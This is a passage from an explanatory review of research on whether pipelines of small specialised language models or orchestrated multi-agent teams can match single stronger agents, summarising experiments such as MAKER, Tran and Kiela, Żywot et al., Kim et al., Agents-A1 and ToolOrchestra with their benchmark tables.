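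The method depends on dividing the task into single moves. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, two runs would rarely agree on all of them, so an answer would rarely get enough votes to win. At 99% accuracy per move, this would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to the formula of Meyerson and colleagues. This supports using short calls but does not test specialists, because every call in MAKER went to the same model with the same instructions.

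A general agent with a Python interpreter could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code, but Meyerson and colleagues tested the models without tools. They accept that code would work, and defend the puzzle as a way to isolate the ability to carry out instructions over many steps. This is a reasonable way to test reliability, but it weakens their claim of a "multi-agent advantage", a result that no single agent could achieve.

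MAKER also depends on someone knowing how to divide the task. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the positions of the 20 disks contain all the information that a later move could need. In the invoice example, nobody knows in advance that a footnote will matter. Cognizant describes the experiment as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues made a start on planning by having models propose ways to divide multiplication problems and vote on the proposals. The system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones at the highest settings. However, long multiplication appears many times in any language model's training data.

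A program must be able to compare the answers to each step. Two runs that choose the same move produce identical text, but two equally good drafts of an order would differ, so they would not count as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though its mistakes would affect the vote count. The researchers could measure each model's error rate beforehand because they knew the correct move at every position, which is seldom possible in office work.

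Finally, the errors must be largely independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled positions, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same position wrong twice. If its errors had depended only on the position, about 22 would have recurred. However, one move in the full run needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly read a stack from the wrong end, mistaking disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk. The wrong votes described the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so they were not all counted together. If they had matched, the correct answer would have had more trouble winning the vote.

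### What a message leaves out

Voting can correct a worker's mistakes but can't restore a fact the worker never received. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) bases a general argument for single agents on this loss of information.

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the message that one model writes from that context for another. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The message may contain less information about the answer than the context does, but it can't contain more, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). This result is called the data processing inequality.

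Tran and Kiela extend this from information to errors. Someone with the full context could write the same message and then decide as its recipient would. The best possible decision from the context is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible decision from the message. In the invoice example, an ideal reader of all twelve invoices can do whatever the drafting specialist does with its four facts, and can also take the footnote into account.

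The argument assumes that the message adds no new evidence. A worker that searches the web does add evidence, although a single agent could run the same search. The argument also assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't. For example, a sum worked out in a message adds no information to the original figures, but it can help the next model avoid a mistake. Perfect use would also require every skill that the specialists have, and a real general model may know less about chemistry than a model trained for it.

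Tran and Kiela argue that an agent that loses track of a long or confusing context is in effect working from a damaged copy, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that this copy is better than a well-written message. Splitting the task can then improve results by filtering the material. It can also improve them by using more computation in total, which is how Tran and Kiela explain many of the advantages that other researchers have reported for groups of agents.

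They tested this on FRAMES and on MuSiQue, another test in which each question requires the model to connect several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Each single agent and each group had the same limit on "thinking tokens", the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, which workers carry out in turn. In the parallel design, workers with different roles, such as solver and sceptic, all receive the whole question. In the debate design, two models each answer the question and criticise the other's answer. The table gives average accuracy over all four models and both tests.

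| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The sequential design, which is the closest to a pipeline, stayed about four points behind the single agent even with 10,000 tokens, while the other two designs nearly caught up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored three to five points higher than the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, although Tran and Kiela report that single agents were statistically tied with the best system at all of those limits. The abstract's phrase "match or outperform" fits the results better than the paper's title does.

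The comparison gives both sides the same number of tokens from the same model. Advocates of small models would rather compare them at equal spending, which would give a cheap model many more tokens. The extra tokens would probably help only up to a point, since the single agent in the table gained less than one percentage point between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The experiment also used no tools, no trained specialists and no model below 30 billion parameters, so it tests the division of work but not the value of specialisation.

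To test the exception, Tran and Kiela damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential design did better than the single agent once they had masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent kept a small lead at the heaviest level of deletion. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the condition probably closest to an ordinary long document.

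The two designs often failed on different questions. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential version missed, and the sequential version correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The sequential version considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes helped it find the answer but sometimes led it off topic. Neither version correctly answered 714 of the 1,175 questions, so always picking the better of their two answers would have got only 39% right.

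### Many agents or one stronger agent

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) ask when using a fixed budget for many agents gives more accuracy than using it for more computation by one agent. In their main model, all the agents vote on the same yes-or-no question. Each group of agents sends its votes to an aggregator, which passes the majority's answer up to the next level. The levels are necessary because an aggregator can read only as many messages as fit into its context window. Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited room, one aggregator that reads everything would do at least as well as any hierarchy, for the same reason that a full context is at least as good as a message based on it.

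They measure accuracy by its distance from chance, so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1. Three quantities then decide the outcome.

- β is the rate at which one agent improves with more computation. Multiplying its computation by x multiplies its distance from chance by x to the power β.
- γ is the reliability of messages. At 1, every vote arrives intact, and at 0.6 the recipient misreads one vote in five. Longer messages raise γ but use up more of the budget.
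- ρ is the degree to which agents share their errors, from 0 for independent errors to nearly 1 for agents that almost always fail together.

Each level multiplies a weak signal by α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g), where g is the gain from a perfectly transmitted majority vote among independent agents. For groups of five, g is 1.875. If α is 1 or less, each level weakens the signal, and the accuracy of a deep hierarchy falls to chance. If α is greater than 1, the distance from chance grows as the number of agents to the power s = log α / log b, where b is the size of each group. With a large enough budget, many agents beat one if s is greater than β, the exponent at which a single agent improves with budget, until the hierarchy approaches its maximum accuracy. Because s cannot exceed one half in this model, adding agents is a poor use of the budget whenever β is greater than one half.

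Liu and colleagues give a numerical example with groups of five, γ = 0.6 and agents that are right 52.5% of the time. In this example, the signal grows only if ρ is below about 0.24. The table shows the results of their formulas for three levels (125 agents) and also includes a single agent, assuming β = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.5% |
| 125 agents, independent errors, perfect messages | 66.0% |
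| 125 agents, independent errors, γ = 0.6 | 53.6% |
| 125 agents, ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.6 | 52.3% |
| One agent with 125 times the computation, β = 0.2 | 56.6% |

When messages are unreliable, 125 agents do about one percentage point better than one agent. If the agents also share errors to a moderate degree, they do slightly worse than one agent. The table leaves out the resources used by the messages, which would make the groups compare even less favorably.

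A pipeline of specialists is closer to what Liu and colleagues call a chain, in which each agent passes its result to the next. Suppose a yes-or-no finding is right 95% of the time and each of five handovers has a 5% chance of reversing it. After the fifth handover, it is right only 77% of the time. In this model, a chain can make the finding more accurate only if its agents add evidence, for example by opening a file or running a test. A specialist that just rewords what it received can only make the finding less accurate.

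Liu and colleagues checked the theory with simulations that followed its own assumptions, so the agreement they found confirms their algebra but isn't evidence about language models. They call the theory a diagnostic tool and describe how to measure each quantity in a real system. To measure ρ, a team would run several agents on the same tasks and calculate how often they fail together. This would be a useful test for a proposed pool of small models, especially if several were distilled from the same large one. The theory is less useful for deciding whether to replace a frontier model, because β describes the same model thinking for longer, and a frontier model may have abilities that a small one can't gain from any amount of extra computation.

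### How real tasks differ

The formulas give conditions for success, but only measurements can show whether a real task meets them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks in controlled stages and studied how agents failed. It collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

Success fell as tasks grew longer, but sometimes much faster than the compounding formula predicts. Wang and colleagues describe robot agents that could reliably move one object but failed completely when a task required three steps in a row. If errors were independent, an agent that is right 99% of the time at one step should complete three steps 97% of the time. Poor planning and forgotten instructions also came to dominate the failures in longer tasks. This finding relies on a language model's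 classifications of the failures, which closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

Voting on individual steps is a weak remedy for such failures. In one of their examples, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. If the plan puts the deletion first, a hundred workers can vote unanimously for it. In another, a user asked for a list of "churned" customers without defining the word, and the agent took it to mean customers who had not logged in for 30 days. Further runs of the same model might well choose the same definition, and their agreement would hide the fact that it was a guess.

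These failures arise before the work reaches a specialist, when a model interprets the request and decides on the steps. The formulas take that stage as given, so a small model's accuracy as a planner has to be measured by experiment.

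## Controlled experiments with small models and divided work

In January 2026, Żywot and colleagues tested whether small models that divide the work can match a larger one. Their orchestrator and its three workers (a web searcher, a coder and a file reader) were 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They mainly compared this system with a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that called the same tools itself. The researchers could switch on "thinking" for each model, which made it write out its reasoning before acting.

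They used GAIA, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, and 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils.

| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 165 | 198 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| 8B model, reasoning, no tools | 8.5% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 8B single agent, tools | 15.2% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
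| 8B single agent, tools and reasoning | 21.8% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| 8B divided system, no reasoning | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| 8B divided system, only workers reason | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| 8B divided system, only orchestrator reasons | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| 8B divided system, all reason | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| 32B single agent, tools and reasoning | 23.0% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% | 6.5% |

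With a reasoning orchestrator, the 8-billion-parameter system matched the 32-billion-parameter agent on GAIA and beat it on AIME. It scored slightly lower on GPQA and MuSiQue, and answered five fewer questions correctly on HLE, where every system did badly. Żywot and colleagues conclude that how a system is organised can matter as much as the size of its models.

On GAIA, however, dividing the work added almost nothing. The same 8-billion-parameter model completed 36 tasks (21.8%) as a single agent with tools and reasoning, while the divided system completed 38, a difference well within chance. The 32-billion-parameter agent also completed 38, so the larger model had hardly any advantage for the division of work to make up.

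The lead on AIME is six problems out of 60, which could be luck. Delegation doesn't explain it, because once the orchestrator reasoned, it answered the AIME problems without calling any workers. Removing the shared memory cut its score from 55.0% to 36.7%, the same score the 8-billion model achieved with reasoning and no tools. On GPQA, the orchestrator made only five worker calls in 198 questions, and without the memory it scored 50.5%, close to the model's 50.0% without tools. The memory contains the orchestrator's own earlier analysis of the question, so the gain on both tests probably comes from one model going over a problem twice. The 32-billion agent had no such memory and might have gained from one too.

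The divided system had a clearer advantage in speed. It took 8.5 seconds per question on average, while the single agent with 8 billion parameters took 24.8 seconds and the one with 32 billion took 34.3. It was faster partly because the orchestrator worked from short notes instead of the full record.

Both sides solved only 23% of the GAIA tasks, far below what single agents have since achieved. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported a GAIA score of 96.0% for one agent with 35 billion parameters, and 59.8% for the general model from which the team had trained it. Better tools explain part of this difference. The Shanghai agent could open web pages and take up to 300 turns, whereas each worker in the earlier experiment gave only one response per call. Still, a tie between two weak agents is poor evidence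 that a pipeline of small models could match a strong agent.

### Whether the planner or the workers matter more

Reasoning helped more in the orchestrator than in the workers. On GAIA, the divided system scored 12.7% with no reasoning, 15.8% when only the workers reasoned and 23.0% when only the orchestrator did. One question asked for a character's reply in an online video. Without reasoning, the orchestrator kept calling a video-analysis tool that did not exist until it had used up all 15 turns. With reasoning, it identified that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Another question asked which shop in a spreadsheet had the lowest revenue relative to its rent. The system read the file correctly with and without orchestrator reasoning, but the orchestrator planned the calculation only when it reasoned.

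Better planning also cut the average number of worker calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, so the orchestrator's reasoning added only 0.6 seconds. Reasoning in the workers added 6.1 seconds, because the number of calls stayed about the same and each took longer. However, the orchestrator sometimes reasoned when it should have delegated. In one case, it decided that an online document was out of reach instead of trying a search.

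The size of the workers hardly mattered when the orchestrator used reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7-billion workers, 23.0% with 8-billion workers and 23.6% with 32-billion workers. Without reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Żywot and colleagues call such systems "planner-limited" and attribute performance mainly to the orchestrator's capacity. Their results support adding reasoning to the planner more than they support making it larger. With reasoning switched on throughout, a 32-billion orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on its workers, slightly below the 24.8% scored by the system made entirely of 8-billion models.

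Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that the workers' strength mattered more than the orchestrator's. They mixed strong and weak models from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information scattered across many websites. For all three companies they tried, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. With Anthropic's models, the team with strong workers and a weak orchestrator scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%.

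The size of the workers' tasks may explain the disagreement. In the Qwen3 experiment, each worker responded once to a short instruction, so the orchestrator did most of the reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' study, each worker ran its own loop, searching and then choosing what to search for next. A 1.7-billion-parameter model may be able to turn an instruction into a search query but not to carry out an investigation. Smaller tasks let a pipeline use weaker workers, but they make the planning harder.

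### Which tasks gain from division

The mixed teams were a small part of the study, whose main results cover 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Developers have not published the sizes of the weakest models, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the study offers no direct evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the independent design, several agents attempt the task separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs workers and checks their results. In the decentralised design, the agents debate. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets workers message each other. Every agent in a team used the same model, and the prompts and tools stayed the same across designs. Each team had roughly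 the same total computation as a single agent.

The table gives average success rates over all the models.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on many websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
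| Workbench | Common office jobs | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The finance tasks are easy to divide. One worker can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third studies the effect on operations, and none needs the others' results to begin. A single agent did these things one after another and often stopped before it had searched widely enough.

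The steps in a PlanCraft task depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall in three turns. An orchestrator divided the same task among three workers, assigning one to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless because the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, and they used tokens that the team needed for the work itself.

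An orchestrator did help against one kind of forgetting. Kim and colleagues measured how often a system failed to use a fact it had already established. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for centralised teams. However, an orchestrator can only keep track of facts that a worker has reported. Centralised teams also took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent, and completed about a third as many tasks per token.

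The study's best-known result is that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and tends to hurt when it succeeds more often. The figure comes from a regression in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The benefit is zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of roughly 45%. The pattern makes intuitive sense, because a team has less to correct when a single agent is usually right, but coordinating takes just as much work.

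The 45% threshold is much less certain than the idea behind it. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself could move the threshold a long way in either direction. The −0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The table also has exceptions to the rule. Debate improved results on Workbench, where single agents scored well above 45%, and an orchestrator made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where they scored well below it. In a separate check on 16 pairs of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the change 15 times, but each pair had only 20 tasks, and the check counted only whichever of the four teams did best.

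The threshold rule compares a team with one copy of the same model, so it doesn't show whether a pipeline of small models can match a larger model. A small model is more likely to fall below the threshold, but if dividing the work raises its score from 20% to 30%, it is still far behind a frontier model that scores 80%.

### A test with simulated customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent works alone once it has the task. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the threshold in customer service, using the airline, retail and telecom tasks of Tau-squared-Bench. They published in advance their plan and the rules for interpreting the results, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The customers were simulated, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played all of them in the main experiment.

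The single agent was the benchmark's standard agent. In the divided system, an orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent used the company's tools, and a policy adviser answered questions about the company's rules. All three ran on the same model as the single agent. Together they could write up to four times the number of tokens that had been enough for the single agent in three-quarters of its conversations.

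Thirteen combinations of model and subject passed the technical checks. The divided system did worse in twelve and about equally well in the other. The average loss was 30.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.6 to 43.6). The models differed most on the telecom tasks.

| Model, telecom tasks | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% |
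| GPT-5-mini | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 94.7% | 23.3% |

The first two rows matter most for the threshold because they are the only combinations clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, yet in both the team scored lower than the single agent. About three-quarters of the average loss across the thirteen combinations came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Without the token limit, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched its single agent, using 5.5 times the tokens, but the GPT-5-nano team still scored ten points below its single agent.

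Customer service is hard to divide because customers supply information a little at a time, so an orchestrator can't plan the whole job at the start. Adding a separate policy adviser also didn't clearly reduce wrong changes to the database, although preventing changes that the rules forbid seemed to be the reason to have one. They fell only from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

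Yang and Shi report a serious design fault in the divided system. The orchestrator never received the tool definitions, so it often directed the database agent to use tools that didn't exist or gave the wrong kind of details. Only 25% of its orders for changes went through exactly as written, while the researchers' plan required 90%. The share rose to 72% when they included the definitions in a 15-task trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment. A better pipeline would probably have lost by a smaller margin.

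In a control run on three of the combinations, a single agent followed a similar cycle of planning and review, within one context and under the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the telecom tasks, it scored 36.0%, close to the ordinary single agent's 34.0% and far above the team's 12.0%. The extra planning was therefore harmless, and the team's loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool definitions, though this control cannot show which. The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the team scored ten points higher than a single GPT-5-nano on the airline tasks, the only clear gain in the study.

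Qwen3.5 4B, in the last row of the table, is an open model that ran on a laptop, yet as a single agent it did better on these tasks than any of the commercial models. Yang and Shi warn that it may have seen the benchmark during training. But if its score is even roughly right, the small model could already do the whole job alone, and the pipeline took away most of that ability.

### Losses at the handover

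One cause of the 4-billion-parameter model's collapse was the format of its plans. The orchestrator had to write each plan in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, but the software could not read 56% of them.

In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) studied this weakness in a simpler setting. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on an ordinary computer and gave it five roles in turn. The first role restated the request as a specification, and the others planned the solution, carried it out, checked it and decided on the final answer. They compared this pipeline with one direct call and with "self-refinement", in which the model answers and then reviews its answer in a second call. They tested all three methods without tools on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of tasks that require writing short Python functions.

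| Method | Mathematics | Code | Tokens per mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 75.0% | 96.3% | 295 |
| Five roles, messages in JSON | 45.0% | 56.0% | 8,688 |
| Five roles, messages in plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% | 3,098 |
| Two calls, second always gives a full answer | 86.2% | 66.5% | 416 |
| Two calls, second only when needed | – | 95.1% | – |

Changing the messages from JSON to plain text raised the pipeline's mathematics score by 37 points, although the JSON scores come from smaller samples of 200 mathematics problems and 50 coding problems. According to Prajapati and Mohite, the model produced faulty JSON 30 to 40% of the time. The system passed it on, so the next role received fragments of notation mixed with reasoning, and by the third or fourth role the work had drifted from the question. The model could also read only 4,096 tokens at once, and the longer JSON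 messages may have pushed out material that later roles needed.

Developers can fix this fault by forcing the model to output valid JSON or by fine-tuning it on a single format. Without such a fix, a pipeline of ordinary small models may perform far worse than one of those models alone.

Even with plain text, the five roles were a poor choice. They scored below a single call on code. On mathematics they beat the direct call but not the first call of the self-refinement method, which was right 85.4% of the time by itself, presumably because its prompt was better. The second call added only 0.8 points.

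The coding results show how much can depend on one sentence of a prompt. In the first version of self-refinement, the prompt for the second call told the model always to present a final function. The model rewrote functions that already worked, breaking 51 and repairing four. With a milder instruction, it repaired two and broke none. This change in wording moved the score by almost 30 points, more than the difference between most of the designs that researchers compare. Kim and colleagues used identical prompts for all designs, which is fair in one sense, but they did not look for the best prompt for each, so some of their teams might have scored higher with different prompts.

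### One agent with a library of skills

If the same model plays every role, the simplest way to avoid losses at the handover is to remove the handover. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) describes how to turn a team into a single agent with "skills", so that a planner, a solver and a checker, for example, become three skills. Each skill consists of a short description, a set of instructions and sometimes a tool. The agent reads the descriptions, picks a skill and follows its instructions, keeping everything in one context.

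Li converted three small teams of agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, into single agents that did the same steps in one call per question instead of three or four. The single agent scored 92% on GSM8K, compared with 94% for the team, and 88% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, compared with 84% for the team. Both scored 100% on HumanEval, but the test in this experiment only checked that the code was valid Python, so it could not have revealed a difference in quality. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time.

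The conversion works only if the agents work in sequence, share all their information and run on the same model. This excludes voting, which depends on independent attempts, and specialists with different parameters. A team that combines an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator with 1.7-billion-parameter workers cannot become one agent without giving up its cheap workers. For the many pipelines whose specialists differ only in their prompts, however, skills offer the same division of labour at a lower cost.

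Models have more trouble choosing the right skill when the library is large. Li gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o lists of up to 200 invented skills and asked them to choose the right one for a task. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused much of this difficulty. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when half of the 20 closely resembled the others, such as a skill for calculating averages and one for calculating sums.

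In libraries of 60 or more skills, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 84% when it chose in two stages, first a group and then a skill within it. Some of the errors in that experiment would have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct. Still, an orchestrator that picks from a long list of specialists makes the same kind of choice, and a pipeline with hundreds of narrow models would need a way to keep the list short at each step.

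### Specialists merged into one model

These experiments gave general models different roles by changing their prompts and tools. None used small models trained separately for their jobs, so the experiments did not test the claim Belcak and colleagues rely on most, that a small model fine-tuned for one job can do it as well as a large one.

The Shanghai team did train specialists, but used them as teachers for a single model called Agents-A1. The team started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It first fine-tuned this model on long examples of agents at work, averaging 45,000 tokens each. It then trained specialists that together covered six domains, including web search, science, following instructions and using tools, and distilled their skills into Agents-A1.

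The student attempts each task itself instead of imitating text by the specialists, and the specialist for that domain acts as the teacher, assessing the attempt token by token. At each position, the training software takes the tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probabilities and calculates a penalty. The penalty is the sum of s × log(s/t) over those tokens, where s is the student's probability and t the teacher's, both rescaled to add up to 1. It is zero when the rescaled probabilities match. Training reduces the penalty, so the student learns what the specialist would have done in situations that the student's own decisions led to, including those that follow its mistakes. Each domain counts equally, so the one with the most examples doesn't dominate.

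| Test | Starting model | Best specialist | Agents-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 59.8% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| HLE, with tools | 47.4% | 50.3% | 47.6% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad (competition problems) | 64.5% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| FrontierScience-Research (research problems) | 2.5% | 54.3% | 40.0% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 70.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| LongBench v2 (understanding long texts) | 59.0% | 62.4% | 60.2% |
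| Tau-squared-Bench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 79.8% |

The merged model kept most of what the specialists had learned. On GAIA, though, the first round of fine-tuning had already raised the score to 95.2%, so the specialists added less than a point. The search specialist's GAIA score is also uncertain, because the Agents-A1 Team gives it as 95.1% in a table and 85.4% in the text. On Tau-squared-Bench, the starting model's 81.2% is its official score, and the merged model scores slightly lower. The team measured only about 33% for the starting model in its own run.

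The team also reports that Agents-A1 matches or beats trillion-parameter models on several tests, including FrontierScience-Olympiad. On that test, only Agents-A1 could use tools, so the comparison does not show that it is equally capable under the same conditions. Stronger models also produced the search examples in its training data, so its ability did not come entirely from its own practice.

The specialists still beat the merged model on six of the seven tests, by 14 points on research problems. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training specialists is worthwhile. A router that sent every question to the right specialist would have done better than Agents-A1. But many real tasks involve more than one domain. A question that needs both a literature search and a scientific calculation would have to go to one specialist with half the skills, or pass between two with the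 losses that handovers cause. The merged model can do both parts in one context.

Agents-A1 is also easier to run. With its parameters stored at four bits each, it needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped laptop has. Six separate specialists of the same size would need more than 100 gigabytes, unless they shared most of their parameters and differed only in small additions like those LoRA trains.

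## Benchmark results of small orchestrators that call larger models

Small models have matched frontier models on hard benchmarks when they could pass part of the work to those same frontier models. In *ToolOrchestra* (November 2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Orchestrator-8B, to do this. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), two percentage points more than GPT-5 with ordinary tools. But Orchestrator-8B could call GPT-5, so the score alone doesn't show how much the small model contributed.

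### How ToolOrchestra works

Orchestrator-8B runs in the same kind of loop as a general agent, reasoning before each tool call, for up to 50 turns per task. Unusually, its tools include other models as well as web search, document search and a Python interpreter. These models are GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, several open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, and one small specialist, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The orchestrator calls GPT-5 the same way it calls a search engine, by writing a name and arguments in a fixed format.

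The orchestrator needs to know what each model is good at to choose well. Su and colleagues had the models attempt ten training tasks, then asked another language model to describe each one based on the results. According to its description, Qwen3-32B is strong in biology, has trouble with exact chemical names and occasionally makes mistakes in function parameters.

The orchestrator began as an ordinary Qwen3-8B, which the team trained by reinforcement learning. It makes eight attempts at each task. For each attempt, the training software records whether the answer was correct, what it cost, how long it took and how often the model called each tool. It then rescales every measurement so that the eight attempts run from 0 to 1, with cheaper and faster attempts scoring higher. A list of weights, also between 0 and 1, represents what the user cares about. The reward is

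R = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ if the attempt solved the task, and R = 0 if it did not,

where each m is a rescaled measurement and each p is the user's weight for it.

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0, and the eight attempts cost between 10 and 30 cents. A correct answer gets a reward of 1.5 if it cost 10 cents, 1.25 if it cost 20 cents and 1 if it cost 30 cents. A wrong answer gets 0, however cheap it was, so giving up early can't increase the reward. If all eight attempts are correct, only cost separates them. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

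The weights for individual tools let users state preferences. In one of the team's examples, an employee with confidential data asks the system to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for web search and OpenAI's o3. The formula rewards calls to the preferred tools but doesn't penalise calls to the others, so it encourages privacy without guaranteeing it.

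Many of the training tasks are synthetic. For each of ten fields, such as railways, restaurants and medicine, a language model generated a database, a set of functions, and requests with a correct sequence of function calls. Another model made the requests harder. Su and colleagues removed tasks whose official solution caused an error, that no model solved in eight attempts, or that required no action, which left 4,063. An attempt succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, works on the right entries and mentions the required information. The team also trained on an existing collection of questions, with GPT-5 judging the answers. The available tools and their prices changed from task to task, so the orchestrator couldn't learn a fixed strategy such as always calling GPT-5.

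### What Orchestrator-8B scored

The table gives the main results. Costs are averages per task over HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | Tau-squared-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 3.2% | 24.2% | – | 0.2¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ |
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4% | 66.3% | – | 6.2¢ |
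| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ |

Orchestrator-8B cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 with basic tools and took 8 minutes per task instead of 20. The gains in accuracy are much smaller, and "wide margin", the abstract's description of the lead on FRAMES and Tau-squared-Bench, is an overstatement. The lead on FRAMES is about 19 questions out of 824. On Tau-squared-Bench, OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure and got 77.7%.

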